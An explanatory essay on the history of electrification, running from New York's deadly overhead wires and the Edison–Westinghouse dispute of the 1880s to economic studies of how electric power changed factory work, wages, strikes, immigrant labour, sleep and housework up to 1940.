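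The companies went to court to fight the requirement to bury their wires, and often won injunctions. Western Union argued that federal law protected its lines because they served interstate commerce. In April 1889, in *Western Union Tel. Co. v. Mayor of the City of New York*, a federal circuit judge rejected most of that argument but protected the wires along the elevated railway until a higher court could rule. The Brush company threatened to leave New York. A blizzard in March 1888 had brought down poles across the city, yet the lighting companies' wires still hung overhead eighteen months later. The companies had one good excuse, because the city had not provided enough subways (underground conduits) to hold the wires.

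### October 1889

In September 1889 lighting current killed at least four men in New York: a company superintendent, two linemen and a fruit dealer. On 8 October it killed another lineman, Charles Erdmann. The next day the Board of Electrical Control told the companies to stop using overhead lighting wires until its expert had certified them as safe.

On 11 October John Feeks, a Western Union lineman, touched a live wire while working at Chambers and Centre Streets. His body hung among the wires for more than an hour in front of thousands of people, with flames coming from his mouth and nostrils, according to CUNY. Mayor Hugh Grant ordered the commissioner of public works to take down every badly insulated lighting wire. On the wet evening of 14 October the Brush and United States companies had shut down on the mayor's orders, and more than a thousand lamps were out. *New York City's First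 Blackout* (Jonnes, 2004) quotes a newspaper's description of "endless tunnels of gloom".

The companies then won an injunction that stopped the commissioner from removing faulty wires unless he first gave written notice and reasonable time for repairs. They claimed that the Board had refused them permits to make those repairs. Later that year, in *United States Illuminating Co. v. Grant*, appeal judges of the New York Supreme Court reversed the order. They reasoned that if the Board had refused permits unfairly, the companies could have asked a court to compel it to issue them, but had not tried. The judges held that anyone may remove, without notice, a public nuisance that threatens life, because "human life is more sacred than the forms of legal procedure". But the commissioner could remove only dangerous wires, and he would have to justify himself if a company sued.

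City crews then cut down miles of wire. Papers Past's *Electric Lighting*, from a New Zealand newspaper of February 1890, carries cables from New York reporting that the Brush company had dismissed all its men, about 500, and that the city was preparing to go back to gas. Putting the wires underground had its own dangers, as some engineers had warned. Gas from leaking mains was seeping into the new subways, where sparks set it off, and one explosion threw several tons of pavement into the air.

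New York did not go back to gas. Sullivan (1995), in *Fearing electricity*, concludes that most New Yorkers, however frightened they were, found it impossible to give up electricity. Over the next few years the poles came down and thousands of wires went underground.

### Edison against alternating current

Edison's network used direct current, which flows one way, at roughly 110 volts. His chief competitor, George Westinghouse, sold alternating current, which reverses direction many times a second. The power a wire delivers is its voltage multiplied by its current, but the heat it wastes rises with the square of the current. Raising the voltage tenfold therefore delivers the same power with a tenth of the current, and the same wire wastes a hundredth as much heat. A transformer, which works only with a changing current, then lowers the voltage before it reaches the house. This let Westinghouse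 use thin wires and a distant power station, while Edison needed thick copper wires and a station close by. Westinghouse boasted that in October 1888 alone he had taken orders for 48,000 lamps, more than the Edison company reported selling in a year.

The Edison side answered with a safety campaign. In 1887 the Edison Electric Light Company published *A Warning*, a pamphlet that reprinted reports of horrific deaths from high voltage. In his 1888 letter, Brown attributed nearly all the deaths from arc lighting to a pulsating form of direct current, but he thought good insulation could make that current safe. He called alternating current "damnable" and wanted to limit it to 300 volts, although he blamed it for none of the deaths he described. The limit would have removed most of Westinghouse's advantage. Edison let Brown use his laboratory, and in July 1888 Brown killed a dog with alternating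 current before an audience at Columbia College.

In August 1889 the New York Sun published 45 letters from Harold P Brown's desk, which suggested that he was not the independent expert he presented himself as. In one, Frank Seymour Hastings, the Edison company's secretary and treasurer, gave Brown a list of Missouri officials who should receive a pamphlet. New York had decided to execute murderers by electricity and had authorised Brown to buy alternating-current generators for the purpose. In another letter, Brown asked Edison for $5,000 so that he could also use one of the generators in a public efficiency test that would embarrass Westinghouse, "head off investors, and prick the bubble". The money would seem to come from another company, Thomson-Houston.

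Hughes (1958), in *Harold P. Brown and the Executioner's Current*, could not find the original of that letter in Edison's archive, but he notes that Brown offered a $500 reward for the conviction of whoever stole his papers, which makes them hard to dismiss as forgeries. Westinghouse also had interests to protect. According to Miskell's *Executions in Auburn Prison, Auburn, New York*, he paid the lawyers who tried to save William Kemmler, the first man sentenced to the chair. Their appeals failed, and the state executed Kemmler in August 1890.

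Feeks's death gave the campaign its best opportunity. Joseph Clarke, a newspaper editor who saw it happen, wrote to Thomas Edison the same day to ask for "a strong word from a strong man". The editor of the North American Review urged Edison to write at once, because the public would probably have forgotten too much by the next issue.

In *The Dangers of Electric Lighting* (November 1889, reprinted by Tesla Universe), Edison argued that all insulation decays, that burying high-voltage wires would only move the deaths to manholes, houses and shops, and that the authorities should cap voltages and send inspectors, as they already did for steam boilers. He wanted direct current limited to 600 or 700 volts and alternating current prohibited. His letter to Jacob Hobart Herrick shows that in the same month, while the injunction was still in force, he tried to get the Evening Post to report that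 one of the companies in the case had no right to overhead wires.

Much of what Edison wrote was true, including that insulation decays and that regular inspection was a good idea. His case against alternating current in particular was weak. By 1890 Brown was publicly blaming it for thirty deaths, but Westinghouse's investigators could trace only one that it might have caused. Neither man was neutral, but Brown's own letter of 1888 counts against him. A commercial rival can be right that a danger exists but wrong about its cause, especially when the remedy he recommends matches his own product. When Virginia legislators considered a restriction in 1890, opponents pointed out that only two of the state's fourteen towns with electricity used the Edison system.

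The proposed ban on alternating current never took effect. In 1892 Edison's company merged with Thomson-Houston, which had sold alternating-current equipment since 1887, to form General Electric. In 1895 large alternating-current generators began operating at Niagara Falls.

### Rules and deaths

New York buried its wires, while fire insurers, who paid for the damage bad wiring caused, turned to testing. "Undertaker's wire" had shown that their early standards were worthless unless somebody checked the goods. In 1894 William Merrill, an electrical inspector, set up a laboratory in Chicago to test equipment for the insurers, and it later became Underwriters' Laboratories. American electricians were then working to several conflicting sets of rules. Insurers, engineers and manufacturers met in 1896 to reconcile them, and the first National Electrical Code followed in 1897. The code had no legal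 force by itself, but cities and states adopted it, and insurers could refuse to cover a building that did not comply.

The code eventually addressed the one specific danger of alternating current that Brown had described accurately. Only a thin layer of cotton or silk inside the transformer separated the street voltage from the household wires, and lightning or damp could break through it. The 1913 edition required installers to connect the low-voltage side of most of these transformers to the earth. If the insulation failed, the high voltage then had a path to the ground that did not run through a person touching a lamp, and the surge would normally blow a fuse. Householders could therefore keep using alternating current with most of this risk removed.

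Figures for the early deaths are rough. In a letter to Thomas Alva Edison, Harold P Brown counted 10 deaths from electric lighting in 1886, 19 in 1887 and 42 in 1888. He relied mostly on newspapers and thought he had found little more than half of the deaths. Federal statistics recorded about 1,140 accidental deaths from electric current in 1970 and about 670 in 1990. Annual deaths were therefore much higher in 1970 than during the panic, but few Americans had any electrical equipment near them in 1888, and nearly all of them lived and worked with it by 1970, so the risk to each user must have fallen greatly. Between 1970 and 1990 the risk per person also fell, since there were fewer deaths even though the population grew by about a fifth.

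Action appears to have averted at least some of the harm, because the harm came before the action and continued where wiring stayed bad. In May 1895, Aaron Lyman was stringing wire on a Cincinnati street when he took hold of a badly insulated one and died in front of a hundred people. Cincinnati Magazine's *When Cincinnati Cautiously (and Dangerously) Accepted Electricity* also cites a 1922 Chamber of Commerce report that blamed several fires on incompetent electricians, who had stapled flexible cords to woodwork and fitted fuses too large to be of any use. It is not possible to tell how much of the improvement came from burying wires, from the electrical code, or from better materials that manufacturers would have sold anyway.

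### The lamplighters

Electric street lighting also threatened the men who lit the gas lamps. New York once employed more than 500 of them, with a union affiliated to the American Federation of Labor. The last two lost their jobs in the summer of 1929, according to Papers Past's *Lamplighters Gone*. About 40,000 gas lamps had disappeared from the city in a dozen years. (NYC Municipal Archives' *The Electric Grid* has gas lighting lasting into the mid-1930s, so a few lamps may have outlived the trade.)

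Lamplighting jobs disappeared in two stages. To light a gas lamp, a man had to insert his lighting stick with a practised twist, pull down a hook and apply the flame, and his wage could support a family. When electric lamps replaced gas, a boy could turn the switches before or after school. Central control then replaced the switches on the street. Sunday Magazine's *The Descent of Lamp-Lighting* (2024), which summarises a 1924 New York Times Magazine article, dates this change from 1904.

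By 1929 ten substations, where the company lowered the voltage from its main plants, controlled nearly all of Manhattan's 40,000-odd street lamps. One mechanic, who also had other duties, could light as many as 2,000 at once. He did this by cutting a separate control current, which ran to relays that held the lamps off by day. The engineers chose this arrangement so that people would notice faults. If a workman's pick severed a control wire, a hundred or more lamps lit up in daylight, and a policeman or passer-by soon told the company. Boys still lit the lamps with keys on a few side streets of the Lower East Side, but the company expected to replace them shortly.

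Baltimore handled the same change more gently. *Lamplighters and Bigger Stories* (McCusker, 2021) reports that about 100 men tended the city's 5,845 gas and gasoline lamps in 1879, or about 58 each, so one New York mechanic could do the work of some 34 Baltimore lamplighters. The job paid poorly, at $32 a month in the 1890s. The mayor appointed the men on the recommendation of ward bosses, who ran the party in each district and expected votes in return. As electric lamps spread after the First World War, many lamplighters stayed on to maintain them. William Taylor, born in 1861, worked for the gas and electric company until he retired around 1930. Baltimore did not put out its last gas lamp until 1957.

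Baltimore's lamplighters probably fared well as much because the conversion was slow as because of anybody's kindness. The lamps were replaced one street at a time, so men could grow old in the job. Political patronage may also have helped. In New York, the whole occupation was displaced, as people had feared. Nobody seems to have traced what happened to the 500 lamplighters there, so it is impossible to say how many found equally good work. The new substation jobs went to mechanics.

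### The Brooklyn streetcar strike

Electricity could also make a job harder without abolishing it. Brooklyn's streetcar companies replaced horses with electric motors in the early 1890s. The new cars averaged 10 to 15 miles an hour, about four times the speed of a horse car, and the companies had their men make more trips in a working day for the same $2. A state law already defined a day's work as ten hours, but nothing limited how many trips a company could fit into it.

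The companies also ran more "trippers", cars for the busiest hours, whose crews earned $1.50 a day. By running trippers for more of the day, they replaced $2 jobs with $1.50 ones. Loud (2021), in *Death of a Trolley Conductor*, a Columbia University history thesis, shows that the men cared about this as much as pay. When about 5,500 workers struck on 14 January 1895, they asked for $2.25 a day, an agreed number of trips, and a rule that three-quarters of the cars run all day.

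Safety was an issue in the strike because the timetable set the cars' speed. The union said that schedules forced drivers to run at 15 to 20 miles an hour, that the companies suspended or dismissed those who fell behind, and that electric cars had killed nearly a hundred people in Brooklyn. The union had an incentive to choose a high number, but its explanation of how the schedules made the cars dangerous is convincing, and many people who were not on strike believed it. Shopkeepers who were losing trade collected money for the strikers, and commuters wrote to the newspaper on their behalf.

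The companies answered that they had to pay for the electrical equipment and could not afford more. This was partly true, since they carried heavy debts and a depression had begun in 1893. They hired replacements from other cities. Strikers overturned wagons on the tracks and cut overhead wires. In the second week the mayor called in the National Guard, whose soldiers shot and killed two men, one on a roof. The strike collapsed and the workers won nothing. Loud argues that the strike later encouraged state legislators to pass reforms that met many of the workers' demands.

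The strikers were right about pace and pay. They mainly wanted a timetable, and did not ask for the horses back. Electric motors later made much larger changes to factory work and housework.

### Altars and cobwebs

Other objections were religious. In 1898 Father John Van Krevel put 216 electric lights on the altar of St Francis Xavier Church in Cincinnati, and the idea of replacing candles proved contentious. Philadelphia's archbishop had banned electric light from his churches, while bishops in New York, Milwaukee, St Louis and Detroit were more relaxed. Evidence could not settle whether a bulb was a suitable offering. The Vatican office in charge of ritual had ruled in 1895 that electricity could brighten a church but could not replace the candles used in worship. The Amish made a similar compromise by keeping the telephone at the end of the lane.

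Complaints about ugly overhead wires were easier to verify. In 1885 a surveyor in Manchester told a parliamentary committee that two to three thousand wires crossed a single street there. *A Mighty Cobweb* (Kay, 2020) takes its title from an official's description of the wires in Bath, a city that depended partly on tourism. Most people had no use for the telegraph or telephone at home but still had to look at the wires. Sir George Campbell, a Member of Parliament, could not identify the owner of a wire that crossed his house. He considered taking an axe to it but held back for fear of killing a child.

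The committee decided that people had greatly exaggerated the danger, and recommended that companies should be free to cross private property unless the occupier appealed to the local authority. Landowners kept refusing permission, which slowed the networks and pushed engineers towards neater arrangements. Newcastle had avoided the problem by insisting on underground wires from the start, after seeing what had happened in London, Liverpool and Manchester, though the telephone company there complained that the rule was choking its business.

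### Electric light and sleep

Electric light also let people stay up later. Edison and those who worried about lost sleep both expected people to sleep less, but Edison thought most people slept too much and regarded the change as progress. Nobody measured sleep in the 1880s, so researchers have looked for places where some people have electric light and their neighbours do not.

Horacio de la Iglesia and colleagues published one such comparison in the *Journal of Biological Rhythms* in 2015. They studied two Toba/Qom communities in northern Argentina that share a history of hunting and gathering. One had free electricity and the other had none. Volunteers wore wrist motion sensors for a week in summer and a week in winter. Those with electricity slept about 43 minutes less in summer, a difference that could have been due to chance, and 56 minutes less in winter. They went to bed later but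 got up at about the same time.

Claudia Moreno and colleagues reported a similar result in *Scientific Reports* the same year. Among 340 rubber tappers in the Brazilian Amazon, those with electric light at home said they slept half an hour less on working days than those without it. In a smaller group, melatonin, a hormone that signals night to the body, rose later in the evening in men who had electric light.

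Two other studies point to a smaller effect. Gandhi Yetish and colleagues (*Current Biology*, 2015) recorded the sleep of 94 adults in three societies without electricity, in Tanzania, Namibia and Bolivia. These adults slept 5.7 to 7.1 hours a night, no more than many people in industrial countries, and fell asleep on average more than three hours after sunset. Andrew Beale and colleagues (2017) compared a town in Mozambique with electricity to a nearby village without it. People in the town slept at later hours, but not for less time.

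The results conflict less than they seem to. Electric light lets people go to bed later, and they lose sleep if they can't also get up later. Rubber tappers, for example, start work early whatever time they went to bed. The comparisons between neighbours are better evidence than the study of three distant societies, which differ from industrial countries in much more than lighting. But none of the researchers chose at random who got electricity, and households that have it may also have television or different work.

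The fear partly came true. People who moved from darkness or firelight to electric light, and still had to get up early, lost perhaps half an hour to an hour of sleep a night. New Yorkers in 1880 had already had gaslight for decades, so the bulb probably affected their sleep less. These studies recorded when and how long people slept but not whether they became ill, so they did not test the larger claim about damage to health.

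## Electric power in factories and homes: what it did to work, 1900 to 1940

Electric motors changed far more people's jobs than electric lamps did. In 1900 most American factories ran all their machines from one steam engine or water wheel. By 1930 electricity supplied about 80 per cent of their power. Economists have used census records, factory reports and old maps of power lines to work out which workers gained and which lost.

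### From one engine to many motors

In a steam-powered factory, the engine turned metal shafts about three inches thick, which hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor. Leather belts connected these line shafts to shorter shafts, and more belts ran down to the machines. As Devine (1983) explains in *From Shafts to Wires*, machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order of the work. The network turned from morning until night even if only a few machines were running, and friction wasted a good deal of the power. If the engine or a line shaft broke, a whole room or the entire factory stopped. Operators spent part of their day filling oilers and shortening belts that had stretched.

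Factory owners probably first used electric motors to drive machinery in 1883. For years most of them replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, one motor drove 1,200 looms. The mill got cheap power from a dam upriver, but the weavers' work stayed much the same. The engineer H. C. Spaulding urged owners to divide their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. Later, manufacturers put a separate motor on every machine, which engineers called unit drive.

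Unit drive let manufacturers place machines in the order in which materials passed through them, and stop one machine for repairs while the others kept running. These changes mattered more than the saving in power. *Gains from factory electrification* (Damron, 2025) cites an estimate that energy made up only 0.5 to 3 per cent of production costs, and another that moving materials took over 20 per cent of the average factory's wage bill. The largest possible saving was therefore in the wages of workers who moved materials, and they had the most reason to worry about the new layout.

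### Why the gains took decades

The economist Paul David showed how slowly electricity spread in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Economists were puzzled at the time that companies had bought so many computers without becoming much more productive, and David pointed out that electricity had followed the same course. By his figures, at the turn of the century, almost twenty years after Edison's New York station began running, only 3 per cent of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the power that drove factory machinery. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* repeats these figures. The horsepower figures that Atack and Bateman compiled in *Power in manufacturing* agree with David's factory estimate and extend it to 1929.

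| Year | Power of all factory equipment (thousand horsepower) | Power of electric motors (thousand horsepower) | Motors' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | 9,811 | 475 | 5% |
| 1909 | 18,062 | 4,582 | 25% |
| 1919 | 28,397 | 15,612 | 55% |
| 1929 | 41,122 | 33,844 | 82% |

Electric motors came to supply more than half of the power driving factory machinery between 1914 and 1919, more than thirty years after manufacturers first used them. David argued that owners had little reason to scrap steam engines and shafts that still worked, and that the big gains required a new kind of building, which engineers and architects had to learn to design. He dated those gains to the 1920s. This fits Devine's figures, which show output per hour of factory work growing by 1.3 per cent a year before 1919 and by 3.1 per cent a year afterwards. Damron cites estimates that electrification accounts for a quarter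 to a half of the growth in manufacturing productivity from 1919 to 1929.

Damron studied what kept factory owners from switching to electricity, using reports that North Carolina factories sent to the state's Department of Labor and Printing between 1905 and 1926. Steam-powered mills were more likely to switch than water-powered mills, whose owners had already paid for a cheap source of power. Corporations switched more often than partnerships or individual owners, mainly because they had more capital. Factories within 30 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant were more likely to have electricity than those more than 70 kilometres away, but factories between 30 and 70 kilometres away were not. Many owners had no supplier and would have had to generate their own power.

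*Powering Up Productivity*, by Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, challenges David's account. They compared industries that used a lot of energy with those that used little, in counties near to and far from early hydroelectric plants, between 1890 and 1940. Productivity rose quickly after electricity arrived and stayed higher. This contradicts the idea that each factory needed decades to learn how to use motors, but not David's figures on how fast electric power spread. An owner could gain soon after switching, even if gains for the country as a whole came only after most owners had switched. Among the mills Damron studied, those that ran entirely on electricity had a much larger advantage than those that kept some steam or water power, which suggests that how owners switched also mattered.

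Electric power reached factories at different times. A weaver in one county might have worked with it since 1905, while another a day's travel away still worked at a belt-driven loom in 1920. Economists can therefore compare workers who had electric power with those who did not yet have it.

### Inside the mills

Damron's best evidence comes from 714 cotton mills, about 5 per cent of which used electricity in 1905 and 83 per cent in 1926. He compared how each mill changed after it switched to electricity with how mills that had not switched changed. This accounts for lasting differences between mills, such as a good location, but not for changes that coincided with the switch, such as hiring a better manager. Electrified mills produced about 10 per cent more per worker. Their output was still about 9 per cent higher after he allowed for the number of workers, spindles and horsepower, which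 points to better organisation and not just more equipment.

The mills did not significantly change the number of people they employed. The highest daily wage they paid rose by about 4.5 per cent for men and 3.5 per cent for women, but the lowest wage did not change for either. Damron thinks the new layouts let mills do without some of the unskilled work of moving materials, but he had no records of individual jobs to check this directly.

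In North Carolina industries other than furniture, tobacco and knitting, electrified factories paid about 16 per cent more on average than other factories and produced over 30 per cent more per worker. Because the difference in pay was smaller than the difference in output, workers in electrified factories received a smaller share of the value of what they produced. When Damron followed 1,140 of these plants from 1915 to 1920, the gains were smaller and the fall in the workers' share was too small to distinguish from chance. Acemoglu and Restrepo's framework predicts such a fall when machines take over tasks, but the evidence for it here is modest.

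Electrified mills had more spindles for each employee, and in the 1920s textile workers protested against the "stretch-out", their name for being made to mind more machines. Like the Brooklyn streetcar men of 1895, they objected to the pace of work, which wage figures don't measure. The stretch-out helped to cause strikes across the southern mills in 1929 and a national textile strike in 1934, which the workers lost. Damron points out that mills could also have had more spindles per worker because they needed fewer people to carry cotton. Both could easily have happened in the same mill.

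In *Taking technology to task*, Gray (2013) classified occupations across American manufacturing between 1880 and 1940 by the tasks they involved, such as clerical work, planning, dealing with people, or skilled handwork. Electrification was associated with higher demand for clerical, numerical, planning and people skills. Among manual workers, it was associated with lower demand for those whose jobs depended on dexterity, who had been in the middle of the skill range. Gray calls this a "hollowing out", because workers at the top and bottom gained at the expense of those in the middle.

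Craftsmen who could make an article from start to finish had the most to lose, because a machine operator could learn to make one part of it in much less time. Their fear that electric machinery would devalue their skill was well founded. However, Gray's results are correlations, and other changes in manufacturing in those sixty years, including the assembly line, also favoured operators over craftsmen. Gray and Damron each looked for an outside factor that had determined which factories got electricity, but neither found one they trusted.

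### Fewer farmers and more machine operators

Gray later worked on a national study that did use such a factor, *Does electricity drive structural transformation?* (Gaggl, Gray and colleagues, 2021). It compared nearly 2,900 American counties between 1910 and 1940, measuring electrification by the length of high-voltage power lines in each county. A simple comparison would be misleading, because power companies built lines where they expected many customers, such as in growing industrial towns.

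They therefore used an instrumental variable, an outside factor that affected who got the technology but should not have affected the outcome in any other way. They chose the amount of hydroelectric power that engineers could generate within 50 miles of a county's centre, which depends on steep ground and flowing water. Companies could ship coal to any city by rail, but they had to generate hydroelectric power where the water fell and build long lines to sell it. Counties near good dam sites got more lines for reasons that had little to do with their residents' jobs.

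For every extra 100 kilometres of line in a county, the share of men working as operatives, or semi-skilled machine operators, rose by about 0.86 percentage points and the share working as farmers fell by about 0.72. The average county, weighted by population, gained about 400 kilometres of line over the thirty years, so electrification added about 3.5 points to the share of operatives and took about 2.9 points from the share of farmers. Nationally, operatives rose from 11.7 to 18.2 per cent of working men and farmers fell from 23.5 to 12.2 per cent. Electricity therefore accounts for more than half of the rise in operatives and more than a quarter of the fall in farmers.

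Nearly all of this happened in rural counties. Cities already had electricity from coal in 1910, and Gaggl and colleagues found no reliable effect there. Cheap power brought factories to the countryside, and men who would otherwise have farmed took jobs in them. Electric machines on the farm cannot have been the main cause of this shift, since only about a third of American farms had electricity even in 1940.

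The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Without the waterpower instrument, the same data give an effect about a sixth as large for operatives and a fifth as large for farmers. Gaggl and colleagues suggest this is because lines went up most in counties where operatives' jobs would otherwise have grown slowly. Waterpower could also have attracted industry in ways other than by supplying electricity. In 1910 the counties with the most hydroelectric potential already had 10.2 per cent of their men in manufacturing, compared with 6.3 per cent in those with the least, perhaps because older mills had grown up beside the same rivers. The study adjusts for that difference, but perhaps not completely. In an earlier draft, Gaggl and colleagues attributed only about 18 per cent of the decline in farmers to electricity.

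The figures also measure the share of working men in each occupation, not the number who had work. The share of operatives in a county could rise because factories hired 100 operatives or because 100 farm labourers gave up looking for jobs. We need different evidence to find out whether electricity created jobs on balance, or improved the lives of the people who changed occupation.

### Strikes and pay in Sweden

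Some of that evidence comes from Sweden, which had little coal and many large rivers. In 1906 fewer than 5 per cent of parishes were connected to an electricity grid, and by 1916 more than 40 per cent were. Strikes became much more common over the same period. In *More Power to the People*, Molinder, Karlsson and Enflo (2021) asked whether the spread of electricity caused the increase in strikes.

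Molinder and colleagues used records for 2,470 Swedish parishes. The state had built power stations at large waterfalls at Olidan in the west and Älvkarleby in the east, then joined them with a main line. Parishes between the two got power early because of their location, and most were rural and not especially industrial. The researchers compared these parishes with the rest of the country before and after the line was built.

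Strikes rose in the parishes that got electricity, but the strikers mostly wanted higher pay, and they struck most often in industries that were hiring. Molinder and colleagues call these strikes offensive, as opposed to defensive strikes against wage cuts or layoffs. Few strikers mentioned machines. The most likely explanation is that employers needed workers more than before and had also bought expensive equipment that earned nothing when idle, so a strike had a better chance of succeeding.

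National figures in an earlier version of the study show the same pattern. Molinder and colleagues counted 1,118 strikes in Sweden between 1906 and 1910, about 15 per cent of them defensive, and 2,336 between 1916 and 1920, 7 per cent of them defensive. The number of defensive strikes stayed at roughly 165 in each period, while strikes for higher wages rose from about 450 to about 1,540. Steep price rises during the First World War must have prompted many of the wage demands, but inflation affected the whole country, so it can't easily explain why strikes rose more in parishes with electricity.

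Workers rarely went on strike against machines, but the machines may still have harmed some of them. In Swedish farming, electric motors could do the threshing that labourers had done by hand all winter. A three-horsepower motor cost about 420 kronor, less than an unskilled worker earned in a year. Farm labourers were hard to organise and had no lasting national union until 1918. Workers whose jobs are disappearing also have very little power to win a strike, even though they have a strong reason to call one. England's Swing riots of 1830 were worst where labourers had few other jobs to go to. Eighty years later, Swedish labourers could look for work in factories or on building sites, and many did.

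Jayes, Molinder and Enflo (2025), in *Power for progress*, then studied individual workers, using the same accident of geography. Earnings were significantly higher in the parishes that got electricity. *How does getting access to new technology (electricity) impact your returns* describes their data on 343,000 people and compares those born in parishes with early electricity with those born elsewhere. Comparing people by birthplace prevents ambitious people who moved towards the new factories from inflating the result.

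Jayes and colleagues found the largest gains among people on lower incomes, whereas in North Carolina the lowest wages in electrified mills did not rise. Both findings can hold because Damron measured pay for jobs within a mill, while the Swedish study measured what people earned wherever they ended up working. A farmhand's move to a job as a machine operator would count as a large gain in the Swedish study but would not appear in Damron's wage figures. The 2024 version of the Swedish study found similar gains where unions were strong and where they were weak, and Jayes and colleagues concluded that electricity itself favoured workers. The evidence supports that for Sweden, where industry was growing quickly, but the American concrete industry in the 1930s shows that workers could also lose from electrification.

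### Concrete plants in the Depression

Morin's *The Labor Market Consequences of Technology Adoption* provides the strongest evidence that cheaper electricity destroyed jobs. He studied American plants that made concrete products in 1929 and 1935, when politicians and trade unions were blaming machines for mass unemployment. Concrete is heavy, and wet concrete hardens within hours, so plants had to be near their customers and could not move to another state for cheap power. They had about 13 workers on average and bought almost all their electricity from the grid. The most common occupation was labourer, so when electricity became cheaper, motors could replace muscle directly.

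Morin needed a factor unrelated to the demand for concrete that made electricity prices fall faster in some places than in others. He used the way states generated their power. Hydroelectric stations already captured about 90 per cent of the energy in falling water, so they had little room to improve. Coal stations captured only about 25 per cent of the energy in coal, and engineers were raising that by using steam at higher pressure. Prices therefore fell faster in states that relied on coal, such as New Jersey, than in those that relied on water, such as California. Morin used each state's reliance on coal in 1927 to predict how far its electricity prices would fall by 1937.

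He then had clerks type up the census forms, which survived only on paper and microfilm, and matched 630 plants that appeared in both years. Where electricity became cheaper, plants installed more electric machinery per worker, and each worker produced more. Workers' share of the plants' income fell. These plants employed fewer people and did not sell significantly more concrete, by quantity or by value.

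Cheaper electricity explains about 15 per cent of the fall in employment at these plants. Most of the rest was presumably due to the lack of construction. Morin found that cheaper electricity had a larger effect than the collapse of the 1920s housing boom. His results held when he included plants that had opened or closed between the two years, as well as those operating in both.

The losses were heaviest in the counties where the Depression was worst, as measured by the fall in farm output. One explanation, which economists call the pit-stop view of recessions, is that an owner with few orders can rebuild the plant without losing sales, much as a racing driver changes tyres when stopping loses the least time. Labourers in those counties then had to compete with machines during a slump, with few other employers to turn to.

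Morin also estimated that when electric machinery became 1 per cent cheaper relative to labour, owners used about 2.2 per cent more of it relative to labour. A figure above 1 means that machines mostly replace manual work instead of making it more valuable. The estimate is close to what other economists have found for machinery and unskilled workers in recent decades, though it comes from a simpler method than his employment results.

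### How electricity both cut and created jobs

Concrete differed from the rest of industry mostly in what happened to sales. When a motor lets 10 people do the work of 13, the owner needs fewer workers unless the plant sells about 30 per cent more. Makers of cloth, radios or cars could cut prices and find new customers across the country. A builder buys only as much concrete as the building needs, and in 1933 few people were putting up buildings at any price. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's terms, the concrete plants had displacement without the growth in output that might have offset it.

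Fiszbein and colleagues found that output and employment both rose in industries and counties where firms had been small before electrification. Where firms had been large, productivity rose but employment did not. One possible reason is that large firms faced less competition and kept the savings as profit, while small ones had to cut prices and so sold more. Concrete doesn't fit this pattern neatly, since its plants were small but still cut jobs. The Depression and the local market seem to explain those cuts better than plant size does.

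National figures suggest that the offset was already weakening before the crash. Devine's index numbers show that American manufacturing output grew by about 41 per cent between 1909 and 1919, while hours of work grew by 25 per cent. Between 1919 and 1929, the decade in which motors took over, output grew by 64 per cent and hours fell by 5 per cent. Any growth in total employment therefore had to come from elsewhere, such as shops, offices and garages.

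Morin's results also cover a shorter time than most of the others, six years compared with thirty for Gaggl and colleagues. A labourer who lost his job in 1931 might have had steady work again by 1942, when war production had increased the demand for workers. Morin's plant records cannot show this, because they do not name the workers. The prediction that electric machinery would put people out of work came true for some concrete workers during the Depression, and for craftsmen whose skills lost value. It did not come true for Swedish workers in general. For Americans as a whole, the studies measure occupations and output better than unemployment.

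### Who worked beside whom

Electric power also changed who worked together. Millions of Europeans moved to the United States before the First World War, and employers often put people from the same country in the same job. In *The Social Consequences of Technological Change*, Benetti (2026) asked whether electrification strengthened or weakened these divisions between national groups. She combined maps of the growing high-voltage grid with census returns for 51 manufacturing industries from 1900 to 1940, leaving out the largest cities. She compared the same industry in counties that had just got power and counties that had not yet.

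After electrification, immigrants made up a larger share of the workforce and US-born white workers a smaller one, while the share of US-born Black workers did not change measurably. The gains went mostly to immigrants from southern and eastern Europe and from non-English-speaking or non-Protestant countries. People from different backgrounds also became more likely to do the same jobs. The change was larger in industries that used a lot of energy and had large factories, which had the most to reorganise.

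Benetti argues that a shared language mattered less because a worker at a fixed station with a separate motor had less need to talk to others or coordinate with them. This explanation is plausible and fits the pattern across industries, but the census did not record how much workers talked to each other. If she is right, the narrow, repetitive jobs that Adam Smith thought would make workers stupid also made it easier for a newcomer from Poland or Italy to get hired. The smaller share of white workers born in the United States does not mean that they lost jobs, since an industry can hire more workers from every group while the proportions change.

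The mixing continued outside the factory. Using census districts as neighbourhoods, Benetti found that manufacturing workers of different origins became less likely to live apart in electrified counties. Counties with more immigrants tended to employ fewer teachers, police officers and other public servants per person, but electrification weakened that link in heavily industrial counties. Marriages between immigrants and people born in the United States became slightly more common, but immigrants did not consistently change the names they gave their children.

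Benetti cannot tell whether neighbours liked each other, and the grid did not reach counties at random. But she found that a county's share of immigrants did not predict when it got electricity, and that electrification did not change the make-up of its overall population. So the factories seem to have mixed people who already lived there. Critics who expected machinery to break up social life would not have predicted this.

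### Housework

Thomas Edison predicted that electricity would make housework easier. In 1912 he told *Good Housekeeping* magazine that it would turn the housewife from a domestic labourer into a domestic engineer, whose home would need less of her attention. About a third of American homes had electricity by 1920. By 1930 more than two-thirds did, but only about one farm in ten. Families bought irons first, then vacuum cleaners, washing machines and refrigerators.

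The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan argued in *More Work for Mother* (1983) that household appliances made housework less exhausting but no shorter, because they left the housewife to do alone what several people had done before. Before gas, electricity and piped water, men chopped wood, children carried water and coal, and many middle-class families hired a servant or sent out the washing. The new equipment removed almost all of the men's and children's chores. It also helped families manage without a servant, and they began to do at home, by machine, the washing they had once sent out.

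Standards also rose. People who had changed their clothes once a week began to change them every day, and magazines and advertisers told women that a clean house and a varied diet were signs of love. The sociologist Joann Vanek found in 1974 that women without paid jobs spent about 52 hours a week on housework in the 1920s and about 55 in the 1960s. Cowan's argument explains why the total could stay steady while each task became quicker.

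*Engines of Liberation* (2005), by the economists Jeremy Greenwood, Ananth Seshadri and Mehmet Yorukoglu, argues instead that household technology could explain more than half of the rise in women's employment over the twentieth century. It cites a 1940s time study in which a farmer's wife washed the same 38-pound load of laundry in about four hours by hand and 41 minutes with electrical equipment. The estimate comes from a mathematical model of how families choose to spend their time. The model assumes that families use the hours they save for something other than more washing, but Cowan argues that many did not.

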